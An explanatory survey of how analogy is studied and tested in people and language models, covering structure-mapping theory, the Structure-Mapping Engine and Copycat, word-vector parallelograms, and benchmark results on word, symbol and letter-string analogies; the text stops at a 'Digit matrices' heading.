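# Analogy Tests for Language Models, from Simple to Deep Analogies

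## What makes an analogy simple or deep

An analogy compares two situations by the relations they share, whether or not the things in them look alike. People use analogies to explain, as when a teacher compares electric current with flowing water, and to persuade. Gentner and Forbus (2025) give a legal example from 2013, when the US Supreme Court struck down parts of the Voting Rights Act, a law against racial discrimination in elections. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who dissented, wrote that dropping those parts because they had worked was like throwing away your umbrella in a rainstorm because you are not getting wet. An umbrella and a law are very different things, but both cases involve the same mistake of concluding that a protection is unnecessary because it has prevented harm.

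Psychologists have long used analogies as test questions. The early ones had four terms, such as "horse is to donkey as wolf is to ____". Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, dates the field's turn to longer and more complex analogies to the 1980s. Researchers now use both kinds to test language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The tests range from easy to very hard, and researchers often call the harder analogies deep.

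People find an analogy easier to map when similar objects play matching roles, and harder when similar objects play different ones. Gentner's encyclopedia entry lists this among the well-established findings about analogy. Gentner and Forbus give the example "Fido chased Fluffy. Likewise, Fluffy chased Squeaky." Fluffy in the first sentence matches Fluffy in the second by appearance, but matches Squeaky by role, because both are chased. The Fluffy of the second sentence then corresponds to Fido, because both do the chasing. A reader has to choose between these mappings, since each character can correspond to only one other. People who understand the comparison choose by role, but the matching name makes this harder.

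### Structure-mapping theory

Most of these tests draw on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's account of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued against applying to analogies the older view that a comparison gets better the more features two things share and the fewer they do not. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, but that does not support the analogy, and a square battery would not weaken it. Similarly, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

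In Gentner's alternative, each thing a person knows about a situation becomes a predicate, a short statement with a name followed by the things it is about. YELLOW(sun) is an attribute, because it describes one object. REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) is a relation, because it connects two objects. A higher-order relation connects statements. For example, CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)] means that the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve around it.

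An analogy maps a familiar situation, the base, onto a less familiar one, the target. People discard the attributes of the objects and try to keep the relations between them. When they can't keep every relation, they favour those that belong to a connected system over those that stand alone. Gentner calls this preference the systematicity principle. *The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) adds two conditions. The mapping must be one-to-one, so that no item in one situation pairs with two items in the other. And if two statements correspond, the things that fill the same roles in them must correspond too, so once the two chases match, Fluffy must correspond to Fido.

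Gentner's main example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom with the solar system. In predicates, with the sun paired with the nucleus and a planet with an electron, it looks like this:

| Solar system (base) | Hydrogen atom (target) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DISTANCE(sun, planet) | DISTANCE(nucleus, electron) | carries over |
| ATTRACTS(sun, planet) | ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron) | carries over |
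| REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun) | REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus) | carries over |
| MORE MASSIVE THAN(sun, planet) | MORE MASSIVE THAN(nucleus, electron) | carries over |
| CAUSE[ATTRACTS(sun, planet), REVOLVES AROUND(planet, sun)] | CAUSE[ATTRACTS(nucleus, electron), REVOLVES AROUND(electron, nucleus)] | carries over |
| HOTTER THAN(sun, planet) | none | drops out |
| YELLOW(sun) | none | drops out |

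The analogy drops YELLOW because it is an attribute. It also drops HOTTER THAN, although this compares two objects just as MORE MASSIVE THAN does. Mass, distance, force and motion constrain one another through the equations of gravity, F = G·m₁·m₂ / R² = m₁·a₁ = m₂·a₂, where F is the force, G a constant, R the distance, m₁ and m₂ the masses, and a₁ and a₂ the accelerations. If the attraction weakened, the distance would grow, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would have to revolve around the planet. The atom obeys equations of the same form, with electric charges replacing masses in the force term. Temperature does not appear in any of these equations. Gentner assumes only that people have some sense, however vague, that these facts are connected, not that they know the equations.

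Gentner's systematicity principle selects relations by their structure and never mentions causes or physics. In her example, "heat is like water" is applied to a warm house in cold weather. A person might know that a vessel of water can have a lid on top, and that water flows out if you puncture the vessel. The second fact is more useful for understanding the house. The principle selects it because a causal statement contains other statements, and so has more layers than a description of where the lid sits. Falkenhainer and colleagues measure these layers by order. An object has order 0, and a predicate has an order one higher than the highest order among its arguments. ATTRACTS(sun, planet) has order 1, the CAUSE statement that contains it has order 2, and a statement that this cause implies something else would have order 3. In the most exact sense used in the literature on analogy, a deep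 analogy is one whose shared relations form a connected structure with several layers.

Early evidence on people fits the theory. Gentner asked people to write out what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant, and had judges mark each statement as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations consisted mostly of relations, but the same people's descriptions of each object alone did not. People also rated analogies as most apt when they had written the most about relations in interpreting them. Falkenhainer and colleagues also cite work in which eight-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, did better on difficult mappings when the base had a systematic structure.

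*Is there a Place for Semantic Similarity in the Analogical Mapping Process?* (Ramscar, Pain and Cooper, 1997) discusses two criticisms of the predicate lists. The psychologist Keith Holyoak pointed out that HOTTER THAN would also belong to a connected system if someone wrote down more about the solar system, such as the sun's warming of the planets and the conditions for life. Systematicity alone would then give no reason to prefer the gravitational system. Ramscar and colleagues don't see this as a serious problem, because a base that offers two equally good mappings may just be a poor choice, and a person who thinks of the sun mainly as a source of warmth may well fail to see the likeness to an atom. The second criticism is harder to answer. If someone wrote ORBITS for the planets and REVOLVES AROUND for the electron, the match would fail, because the theory matched relations by name.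 Gentner and Forbus now allow people to restate two relations as a more abstract one that covers both. For example, "Fido raced around after Fluffy" and "Mary repeatedly texted Fred" both become cases of pursuing. This solves the problem, but it adds a step in which someone has to see that texting can be a way of pursuing.

### Near, far, look-alike and unrelated

Attributes and relations can agree or disagree independently, which gives four kinds of comparison. Gentner's own examples, all with the sun or the solar system on one side, fill the four cells:

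| | Surface alike | Surface different |
|---|---|---|
| **Relations shared** | Near analogy: "The X12 star system in the Andromeda galaxy is like our solar system." | Far analogy: "The hydrogen atom is like our solar system." |
| **Relations not shared** | Look-alike: "A sunflower looks like the sun." | Unrelated: "Coffee is like the solar system." |

Gentner calls the four types literal similarity, analogy, mere appearance and anomaly. Later work often uses the labels "near" and "far". *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023), a test of language models on short stories, sorts story pairs into near and far analogies and near and far "disanalogies". Each question shows one story and two candidates, only one of which is a true analogue. A solver that merely counts shared characters and settings gets the answer right when a near analogue is paired with an unrelated distractor, but gets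 it wrong nearly every time when a far analogue is paired with a look-alike.

The boundaries in the table are not sharp. Gentner treats the difference between near and far as a continuum, in which two situations that share relations become more literally similar as they share more attributes. Researchers also differ on what counts as surface or structure. Sourati and colleagues count a relationship between two characters, such as one being the other's mentor, as a surface feature, and treat two stories as sharing a system of relations when both illustrate the same proverb, such as "no pain, no gain". For Gentner, being someone's mentor is a relation, and it would count for little in an analogy only if it were not connected to other relations.

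### How the Structure-Mapping Engine works

Falkenhainer and colleagues turned the theory into a program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, which takes two lists of predicates and returns the possible mappings between them. One of their examples compares water flow with heat flow. In the first situation a pipe connects a beaker to a vial, and water runs from one to the other. In the second a metal bar connects a cup of coffee to an ice cube, and heat passes along it. The program receives these facts:

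| Water flow (base) | Heat flow (target) |
|---|---|
| FLOW(beaker, vial, water, pipe) | FLOW(coffee, ice cube, heat, bar) |
| GREATER[PRESSURE(beaker), PRESSURE(vial)] | GREATER[TEMPERATURE(coffee), TEMPERATURE(ice cube)] |
| GREATER[DIAMETER(beaker), DIAMETER(vial)] | |
| CAUSE[the pressure difference, the flow] | |
| LIQUID(water), FLAT-TOP(water) | LIQUID(coffee), FLAT-TOP(coffee) |

The target list lacks a cause, which the comparison is meant to supply. The lists also contain two distractions. The beaker is wider than the vial, which doesn't affect the flow, and both situations contain a liquid with a flat top, which suggests pairing the water with the coffee.

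The program begins with local matches. It pairs every statement in one list with every statement of the same name in the other, and then pairs the things those statements are about. PRESSURE and TEMPERATURE have different names, but both stand for quantities, and the program can pair different quantities when the relation above them matches. At this stage, the fourteen local matches can contradict each other. The temperature difference pairs with both the pressure difference and the difference in diameter, and the water pairs with both the heat and the coffee.

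Next the program collects the local matches into the largest groups that satisfy the two conditions on a mapping, one-to-one pairing and role-for-role correspondence. Three groups survive:

- Pressure difference with temperature difference, and flow with flow. The beaker goes with the coffee, the vial with the ice cube, the water with the heat and the pipe with the bar.
- Diameter difference with temperature difference. The beaker goes with the coffee and the vial with the ice cube.
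- Liquid with liquid and flat top with flat top. The water goes with the coffee.

The flow would also have been consistent with the second group. It joins the first because the CAUSE statement in the base ties the flow to the pressure difference, and the program first merges matches that fall under the same statement in the base. The higher-order relation therefore affects the grouping even though it has no match in the target.

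The program then finds statements in the base that connect to a group but are missing from the target, and copies them to the target, replacing each base object with its paired target object. The first group yields one new statement, CAUSE[the temperature difference, the flow of heat], and the other two yield none. If the target list had also lacked the FLOW statement, the program would have proposed a flow and created placeholders for whatever corresponds to the water and the pipe.

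Finally, it scores the groups. Each local match gets points and passes 80 per cent of them down to the matches beneath it, so a pair of objects beneath a lot of matched structure gets a high score. The beaker and the coffee get 0.93, because both the flow and the differences above them match. The pipe and the bar, which appear only in the flow, get 0.63. A group's score is the sum of its matches' scores. The first group scores well above the other two. The diameter group gets 3.94, and the liquid group, which is based only on appearances, gets 2.44. Falkenhainer and colleagues ran this example with rules that accept matches between attributes. Their rules for analogy proper accept such matches only where the attributes belong to a larger structure.

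The score measures only structure. The program cannot check whether a temperature difference really causes heat to flow, and its designers leave that to other programs. It also cannot determine whether the analogy is useful.

### The objection that the facts come ready-made

Before the program started, someone had decided that heat travels from one place to another along a path, and had written that down in the same four slots, under the same name, as the movement of water. For a person who did not already think of heat that way, seeing this would be most of the insight. The program only has to search for the best alignment, which it does quickly.

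Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) argued that people understand a situation by building a description of it, that the same situation can be described in many ways depending on context, and that choosing a good description is the hard part of analogy. Their main criticism of the Structure-Mapping Engine was that whoever prepared its published examples had already done this part, by shaping each description so that the analogy would work, which made the program's success "somewhat hollow". They made the same complaint about BACON, a program that rediscovered scientific laws, including Kepler's, from data its makers had already reduced to the relevant numbers, help that Kepler did not have. They also argued that adding a separate module to produce the descriptions would not fix the approach, because in people describing and matching shape each other as they go.

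Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell had built a rival program along these lines. Copycat solves analogies between short strings of letters and works out its own description of each string, which depends on the strings it is comparing. Elsewhere, Hofstadter compared a theory of analogy that skips the extraction of the gist to a theory of musical beauty that leaves out melody and harmony.

Forbus, Gentner and colleagues (1998), in *Analogy just looks like high level perception*, collected these remarks and answered them. The inputs to their program usually contain irrelevant facts and misleading matches, as the water example does, so the program has to find the right mapping among competing ones. Some of the inputs are much larger than anything Copycat handles, and in some studies other programs produced the inputs. Their best case is PHINEAS, a program that learned physical theories. When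 its users described how temperatures change after a hot brick goes into cold water, PHINEAS had no concept of heat to explain this. It searched its memory for a similar pattern of change and found liquid flowing until two pressures become equal. It then used the Structure-Mapping Engine to build a new process modeled on liquid flow, which amounts to heat flow. Forbus and colleagues argued that building a description and matching it can therefore alternate and still be studied separately.

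I think the reply answers the narrower criticism but not the broader one, because PHINEAS still started from a tidy description of how the brick's temperature changed.

 

Gentner and Forbus report that for the past two decades other systems have computed most of the inputs to the Structure-Mapping Engine. One of these systems, CogSketch, works out relations such as "above", "inside" and "touching" from drawings and slides. With the Structure-Mapping Engine doing the matching, it scores at the 61st percentile on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used test of reasoning with geometric patterns. This approach works for shapes on a page, where a short list of spatial relations is enough for many problems, but nobody has a comparable list for stories or scientific problems.

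The objection also applies to language models, in a different form. Their input is ordinary text without predicates, so they must find any analogy in the raw description. But a test writer can still reveal much of the analogy by how the question sets out its parts.

### Ways to make a test deeper

Abstraction means picking out a pattern that holds whatever the particular objects are. An analogy test measures abstraction only if the solver cannot reach the answer in an easier way, and a language model has at least two. It can match similar wording, or it can recall the answer. Many textbooks compare the atom to the solar system, so a model that completes that analogy may be repeating what it has read. Gentner's encyclopedia entry describes the dispute over the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4 as a question of whether they were finding the answers in their training data. Test-writers have five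 main ways of making an analogy deeper, and most of them prevent the solver from relying on similar wording.

- They can add relations, so that the solver has more correspondences to keep consistent. Fido and Fluffy involve one relation, the atom at least four.
- They can use higher-order relations, so that the solver must match why things happen as well as what happens. This does not always make a problem harder. Connected structure helped the eight-year-olds, and the Structure-Mapping Engine runs slowest on long lists of unconnected facts, where little rules out a wrong pairing. The difficulty lies in noticing the structure in the first place.
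- They can increase the distance between the two domains. By Gentner's rules this leaves the analogy exactly as good as before, but it removes the surface resemblance that would have pointed to the answer. Sourati and colleagues cite several studies in which people found far analogies harder to recognise.
- They can add a look-alike among the answers, so that surface resemblance points the wrong way.
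- They can leave the situations unparsed. A four-term word puzzle tells the solver which items to compare, while two paragraphs of prose do not. At the extreme the solver must also think of the base unaided, which people often fail to do.

A test can be deep in one of these ways and shallow in the others. "Fluffy chased Squeaky" has a strong look-alike but only a single relation. The atom and the solar system are far apart and share a layered structure, but Gentner's list presents the relations already sorted, and the analogy is so famous that a model could get it right from memory.

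## Word pairs and small sets of related words

The shortest analogy test uses four words. Psychologists write it A:B::C:D, meaning "A is to B as C is to D". In one format, the solver sees A, B and C and supplies D, as in "cat is to kitten as dog is to ____". In the other, the solver sees A and B and chooses among several complete pairs. The SAT, the US college entrance exam, had a section of the second kind until 2005. One question gave "audacious is to boldness" and five options. The answer is "sanctimonious is to hypocrisy", because in both pairs the adjective describes a person who has the quality the noun names. "Remorseful is to misdeed" is a tempting wrong answer because the two words often go together, but remorse is a reaction to a misdeed.

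These questions usually depend on one relation. The solver must decide how A and B are related, then find a D that is related to C in the same way.

### The parallelogram method

*Parallelograms revisited* (Peterson, Chen and Griffiths, 2020) traces the history of a geometric method for solving analogies that the psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973. They placed animal names as points in a space, with similar animals close together, and treated a relation as the direction and distance from one point to another. If A:B and C:D share a relation, the four points form a parallelogram, so the missing word D is the one nearest to the point B − A + C.

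The idea came back in the 2010s with programs such as word2vec and GloVe. They give each word a vector, a list of typically 300 numbers, based on the words that appear near it in text. Nobody trained these programs on analogies, yet queen − king + man is close to woman.

An invented example shows the steps for answering "cat is to kitten as dog is to ____". Each word has three numbers, which stand for how cat-like, how dog-like and how young the animal is.

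| Word | Cat-like | Dog-like | Young | Cosine with dog | Cosine with (2, 8, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| kitten | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| dog | 2 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| puppy | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| wolf | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Kitten minus cat is (0, 0, 3), or three more units of youth. Adding that to dog gives (2, 8, 4). No word has exactly this vector, so the method looks for the word whose vector points in the most similar direction, measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine between dog and (2, 8, 4) is (2·2 + 8·8 + 1·4) / (√69 · √84) = 0.95.

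Wolf is the closest word to dog, but adding the step from cat to kitten gives a point that is closer to puppy than to wolf. That point is still closer to dog than to either of them, because the step is short compared with the vectors themselves.

The usual remedy is to exclude A, B and C as answers. Linzen (2016) measured the effect of this rule in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, with a standard set of problems in 14 categories such as capitals, currencies and plurals. Without the rule, the nearest word was C in 93 per cent of cases and B in another 5 per cent. With it, the method found the right word 53 to 60 per cent of the time, depending on the vectors. That is far above chance, since any word in the vocabulary could be the answer. Accuracy in one set of vectors ranged from 13 per cent in the worst category to 90 per cent in the best. Linzen notes that a person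 would also rule out the three given words, but a rule that a programmer adds is not evidence that the vectors encode the relation.

Linzen also tried shortcuts that ignore the relation. Choosing the nearest word to C got 70 per cent of the plurals right, because "bananas" is close to "banana" whatever the example pair is. Stepping in the opposite direction still got 45 per cent right. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the step is consistent, but accuracy on US cities fell from 69 per cent when the answer was the state to 17 per cent when the answer was the city. The full method still beat the shortcuts in every category, so the vectors hold some relational information, though less than the method's overall accuracy suggests.

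### Grading by relation and by distance

Word analogies can be graded by type of relation. A 2012 research competition, SemEval, supplied a widely used set of word pairs in ten broad types, including part and whole (car:engine), contrast (old:young), cause and purpose (joke:laughter) and a person with their instrument (farmer:tractor). Peterson and colleagues asked people to rate how similar the relations in two pairs were, and compared the ratings with the parallelogram method's predictions. The method did best on the type that includes farmer:tractor. When it compared only the directions of the steps between word vectors, it failed completely on contrasts, on near-synonyms such as car:auto, and on pairs such as harmony:discordant, where the second word names a quality that the first lacks. It probably failed on near-synonyms because two words with nearly the same vector have almost no step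 between them, so its direction means little.

People's ratings also depended on which pair came first. This is a problem for any account that treats relational similarity as a distance, because distance is the same in both directions.

The other way is by semantic distance, or how far apart the two pairs are in meaning. "Answer is to riddle as solution is to problem" is a near analogy, and "answer is to riddle as key is to lock" is a far one. Green, Kraemer and colleagues (2010), in *Connecting Long Distance*, computed the distance with latent semantic analysis, an older way of getting word vectors from text. They combined the two words of each pair into one vector and subtracted the cosine between the two pair vectors from 1. Separately, 84 students judged whether the pairs came from similar or different domains, and the researchers kept only items on which more than 90 per cent agreed.

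Green and colleagues then had 23 people judge 120 items as true or false analogies while lying in a brain scanner. The first word pair in each analogy appeared three times, in a near analogy, a far analogy and a false one. People took longer over more distant items (a correlation of 0.36), and the student raters found them harder (0.43). Accuracy did not reliably fall with distance, but it was about 93 per cent overall, which left little room for differences between items, and participants only had to recognise an analogy that was already complete.

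The distance between word pairs can also change the relation a solver needs. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* gives the pair furnace:coal. This pair matches woodstove:wood because both involve burning, but it matches stomach:food only if digesting counts as a kind of burning.

### Models and people on single pairs

Language models reached the human average on SAT analogies in 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested GPT-3 on 374 of these questions. It got 53.7 per cent right with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 65.2 per cent with several. College applicants averaged 57 per cent, and guessing would give 20 per cent. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then tested GPT-3 on four sets of word analogies, which they believed were all the sets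 with human results for comparison. On a test built at the University of California, Los Angeles, it matched or beat people on categories, functions, opposites and synonyms. By 2025 a GPT-4 model scored far above the human average on the SAT questions.

Multiple-choice questions of this kind no longer separate strong models from people, and they are old enough that models may have seen them in training. Open completion gives more to compare. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) used 846 problems that Peterson and colleagues had already given to people: 80 from Green's near and far items, 178 from a similar study, and 588 from the SemEval pairs. Six models answered every problem 40 times each, giving 203,040 responses to compare with 26,265 from people. The models were GPT-5-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI and four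 with downloadable weights: DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3, and Gemma 3.

The researchers had 390 people rate completions of the SemEval problems on a seven-point scale for how similar the C:D relation was to the A:B relation. Raters slightly preferred the answers of five of the six models to the human answers. GPT-5-mini had the largest lead, 0.18 of a point, and the smaller Qwen3 model had none. Some model answers scored higher than any human answer. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ____", models gave "shock", which scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

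Most of this lead came from the weaker human answers. People's answers were more varied, and the most common one made up 64 per cent of human responses on average, against 85 per cent for models. Part of the models' consistency came from a setting on the four open models that excluded their least likely words. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model was ahead and two were slightly behind.

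Liu and colleagues think the models were probably not copying answers from their training text, because most of the distinct model answers did not match any participant's answer. This is weak evidence, since around thirty people answered each problem and the training text is enormous.

Results varied with the type of relation. On opposites, people and models gave nearly the same answers. Models did better on pairs that link a person with a state, such as novice:inexperience. They completed "child" with "immaturity", while people most often wrote "youth". Some relations were ambiguous. A diary's writer is also its subject, so "diary is to person as biography is to ____" can be completed in two ways. People answered "author" and models "subject". Liu and colleagues consider both answers legitimate, but raters tended to favour the more familiar reading, so the ratings may undercount good answers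 based on the less obvious one.

The study also found limited support for the parallelogram account. For both people and models, closeness to C alone still predicted the full spread of answers better than the parallelogram did, but it did not explain which answers raters liked. Raters favoured the models' answers most on problems where those answers fitted the parallelogram better than the human ones did, using GloVe vectors, and where the models used rarer words. Vectors taken from inside the four open models predicted the ratings much less well, so the result does not show that the models solve analogies by parallelogram arithmetic. Liu and colleagues conclude that the parallelogram describes what people judge to be a good word analogy, not how people or models come up with one. Even as a description of those judgements it is weak, since adjusting the GloVe vectors to fit parallelograms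 better raised the correlation between the prediction and the ratings only from 0.16 to 0.24.

### Several options that all fit

Many pairs of words are related in more than one way. London, for example, is England's capital, its largest city and its financial centre. *From Prototypical to Relational* (Das and Balke, 2025) uses this to build a multiple-choice test of 1,210 questions in which all four options are reasonable. In one question, the starting pair is Washington and the United States, and the options are Seoul and South Korea, Moroni and Comoros, Kingstown and Saint Vincent, and Ottawa and Canada. All four cities are capitals, so the model has to choose the pair that fits best.

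Das and Balke marked the same questions with three different answer keys, each based on a different idea of the best fit, rather than sorting the questions into levels of difficulty. Random guessing would score 25 per cent with any of the keys.

| Answer key | What it picks | Best score by any model | GPT-4.1, without and with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational overlap | The pair that shares the most relations with the first pair, weighted by importance | 36% | 30%, 31% |
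| Context similarity | The pair that Wikipedia sentences describe in the most similar way | 48% | 40%, 38% |
| Prototypicality | The pair that is the most typical example of the relation, which favours famous ones | 53% | 42%, 40% |

For Washington, the answer is Seoul under the overlap key and Ottawa under the prototypicality key. GPT-4.1 answered Ottawa. Das and Balke conclude that models rely on shallow associations and typical examples rather than matching relations.

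The scores don't fully support that conclusion. Without a hint, a model could not know which key would mark its answer, and a solver who always chose the most typical pair would do badly on the overlap key however well it understood the relations. The results with hints are stronger evidence. For the overlap key, the prompt listed the first pair's relations with their weights and explained how to compute the overlap, and most models still scored near 30 per cent or lower. But the model also had to work out the relations and weights for each option, and the correct answer depended on weights that GPT-4.1 had assigned when Das and Balke built the test. They compared GPT-4.1's rankings with those of seven experts on only twelve pairs, all countries and their capitals, and found good agreement (0.79). No people took the finished test. The best overlap score came from the 8-billion-parameter version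 of Llama 3, while the 70-billion version scored 26 per cent with the same hint, which is odd for a test of reasoning. The study does show that models tend to choose the famous answer when several fit.

The overlap key also adds up shared relations whether or not they are connected, so it does not measure depth in Gentner's sense. Two capitals that are also the largest cities in their countries score higher than two that are not, even if neither fact explains the other.

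### From one relation to several

Tests move towards connected structure when the solver has to keep several correspondences consistent at once. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues, 2024) does this by pairing small sets of words with patterns of symbols. In one question, "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, and the solver has to say what goes with "oval". Stretching a shape turns capitals into small letters, and going from the square family to the round family removes one letter, so the answer is c c.

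The researchers tested 194 Brown University students, most of them undergraduates, across this and a second experiment. Each person answered four questions in a row and saw the correct answer after each one. The models also received the earlier questions and answers. The three strongest models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-405B, were released in 2023 or 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models, but they show which changes to a question are worth testing.

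On the basic version, none of the three was significantly worse than people, although with only eighteen people in that condition a modest gap could have gone unnoticed. Musker and colleagues then changed one thing at a time:

| Change to the question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant row added, such as "pillow" with A P | About 0.25 lower | About 0.25 lower |
| The rows in a different order | About the same | Clearly lower |
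| The words removed, leaving only the symbols | About 0.9 correct | GPT-4 0.9, Claude 0.8, Llama 0.5 |
| All the words unrelated, such as "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug" | About 0.15 lower | GPT-4 0.6 lower, Claude 0.5 lower |
| Only the last word unrelated, such as "lime" after three shapes | Much lower | Much lower |

(In the first, second and fourth rows the comparison is with the basic version.)

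Unrelated words separated people from models, but the irrelevant row, the most obvious distraction, did not. People and the better models could finish the pattern in the version with only symbols. When the words were plainly meaningless, people mostly ignored them and still finished the pattern, while the models often failed, apparently because they kept trying to use the words. People made a similar mistake when three related words led them to expect a fourth.

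The version with only symbols also shows that a solver can get the answer to the basic test without making the analogy. Musker and colleagues therefore wrote a version that blocks this shortcut. "Pants" goes with H # H, "glove" with X # X, "torso" with V, "foot" with Z, "head" with M and "shirt" with V # V, and the solver has to give the symbols for "hat". "Torso" and "shirt" show that clothing gets the symbol of the body part it covers, written twice with # between. A hat covers the head, so the answer is M # M. Someone who looked only at the symbols could find four reasonable answers. People and Claude 3 Opus got about 70% of these problems right, and GPT-4 and Llama-405B about 35%.

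In the second experiment, the symbols depended on properties of each word. "Horse", "cat" and "dog" each went with four asterisks, "ant" and "bee" with six exclamation marks, "chicken" with two and "spider" with eight. The answer for "human" is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs and asterisks mark mammals. In Gentner's terms, having four legs is an attribute, so this analogy is no deeper than the one with shapes. It is harder in another way, because the solver has to discover which of the many facts about a horse matter. Chalmers and colleagues accused the Structure-Mapping Engine's designers of doing this part of the work in advance.

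Claude 3 Opus's performance did not differ significantly from people's on any of the four versions of this experiment. GPT-4 did better than people when two non-numerical properties determined the symbols, scoring about 0.7 against 0.4, but it fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 when the number of symbols had to match a numerical property, such as number of legs. Musker and colleagues attribute this failure to counting, because GPT-4 also got the number of symbols wrong in a simpler check that did not involve the meaning of the words. Both models also had trouble with reordered rows and unrelated words, which counting does not explain.

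## Letter strings and number matrices

Letter-string problems need almost no knowledge of the world. A typical one shows the string a b c d changing to a b c e and asks the solver to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because they read the change as "replace the last letter with the letter that follows it in the alphabet".

Douglas Hofstadter devised these problems to study analogy without the complications of real situations. According to *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System* (Mitchell, 2001), a solver may use the order of the alphabet in both directions, the difference between first and last, and counting up to about three, but not facts such as "s is the nineteenth letter."

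Every example fits more than one rule. If abc changes to abd, then ijk could become ijd ("replace the last letter with d"), stay as ijk ("replace every c with d") or become abd ("replace any string with abd"). Almost everyone prefers ijl ("replace the last letter with the next letter in the alphabet"). Test writers choose which rule counts as correct, usually the one they expect most people to prefer, so an answer marked wrong may follow another valid rule.

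Harder problems change the second string so that the obvious rule no longer fits. In these examples from Mitchell, abc always changes to abd:

| Second string | What the solver has to notice | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| iijjkk | Pairs of letters play the part of single letters | iijjll |
| kji | The alphabet runs from right to left | lji |
| mrrjjj | The groups have 1, 2 and 3 letters, so the next length after 3 is 4 | mrrjjjj |
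| xyz | z has no next letter | wyz |

Most people instead answer mrrkkk to the third problem and xya to the fourth. The answer xya treats the alphabet as a circle, which Mitchell and Hofstadter ruled out because they wanted to see what a solver does when the obvious rule fails.

The answer wyz comes from noticing that abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it. If the two strings are mirror images, a corresponds to z and c to x. "Last letter" then becomes "first letter", and "next in the alphabet" becomes "previous in the alphabet". Each of these changes supports the others, much as the connected relations do in Gentner's comparison of the atom with the solar system. The rule is now "replace the first letter with the letter before it in the alphabet", which turns x into w. Many people find this answer the most satisfying once they see it, even if they did not think of it.

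### How Copycat finds an answer

Hofstadter and Mitchell built a program called Copycat to model this kind of thinking. It runs many small programs called codelets, rather than following a fixed sequence of steps. Each codelet does one job, such as checking whether two neighbouring letters are the same. Copycat also has a network of concepts, including "group", "last", "successor" and "opposite". When codelets find an example of a concept, the concept becomes more active, and the program runs more codelets that look for it.

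With iijjkk, some codelets detect that the two i's match and group them, and others do the same with the j's and k's. *Overview of Copycat*, an online summary, describes how codelets can then join the three pairs into one larger group in alphabetical order. The string now has the same structure as abc, with pairs in place of letters. The c corresponds to kk, so "replace the last letter" becomes "replace the last group", and the answer is iijjll.

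Copycat can't try every possible description, so it explores many at once and spends more effort on the promising ones. Its choices are nearly random at first. As the parts of a description begin to fit together, a number called the temperature falls, and the choices become less random.

On xyz, the program fails to find a successor of z. The temperature rises again, which makes the program more likely to undo existing links. The failure also activates the concept "last letter of the alphabet", which is close to "first letter of the alphabet" in the network. If codelets then link the z to the a, the other changes can follow, and the program answers wyz. Because its choices involve chance, it gives this answer only on some runs.

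Copycat therefore does some of the work of building descriptions, which Chalmers and colleagues say the makers of the Structure-Mapping Engine did for their program. But it builds them only from concepts its makers supplied, including group length and the two ends of the alphabet, which are exactly the concepts needed for the mrrjjj and xyz problems.

### Grading by generalisation steps

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the study that gave GPT-3 four sets of word analogies, also turned letter strings into a graded test. It used six transformations:

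| Transformation | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Successor | a b c d → a b c e |
| Predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

The difficulty comes from differences between the example and the question, called generalisation steps. The question might use numbers instead of letters, double each letter, use a longer string, reverse the order, put an x between the letters, or skip every other letter. Each problem has zero to three of these steps.

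- **No steps.** a b c d changes to a b c e, and the question is i j k l. The last letter moves on by one, so the answer is i j k m.
- **One step.** The example is the same, but the question is i i j j k k l l. The rule now applies to pairs, which gives i i j j k k m m.
- **Two steps.** a b b c changes to a b c, and the question is 1 1 2 2 3 3 3 3 4 4. Numbers replace letters, and each number appears twice, so the repeated item is the second pair of 3s. The answer is 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4.
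- **Three steps.** a b c changes to a b d, and the question is l l x k k x j j x i i x. The solver has to ignore the x's, treat each pair as one item and read from right to left. The string then runs i, j, k, l, and the final item, l, becomes m. The answer is m m x k k x j j x i i x.

The last problem has another reasonable answer. A solver who reads the string from left to right, as a sequence going backwards through the alphabet, would change the i's to h's. Some people change kji to kjh for the same reason.

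The number of steps is a rough measure of depth. As steps are added, the solver must redescribe the question in more ways before the rule fits, but the relations in the example stay the same. The measure also counts lengthening a string the same as reversing it, although lengthening barely changes the rule.

### Digit matrices

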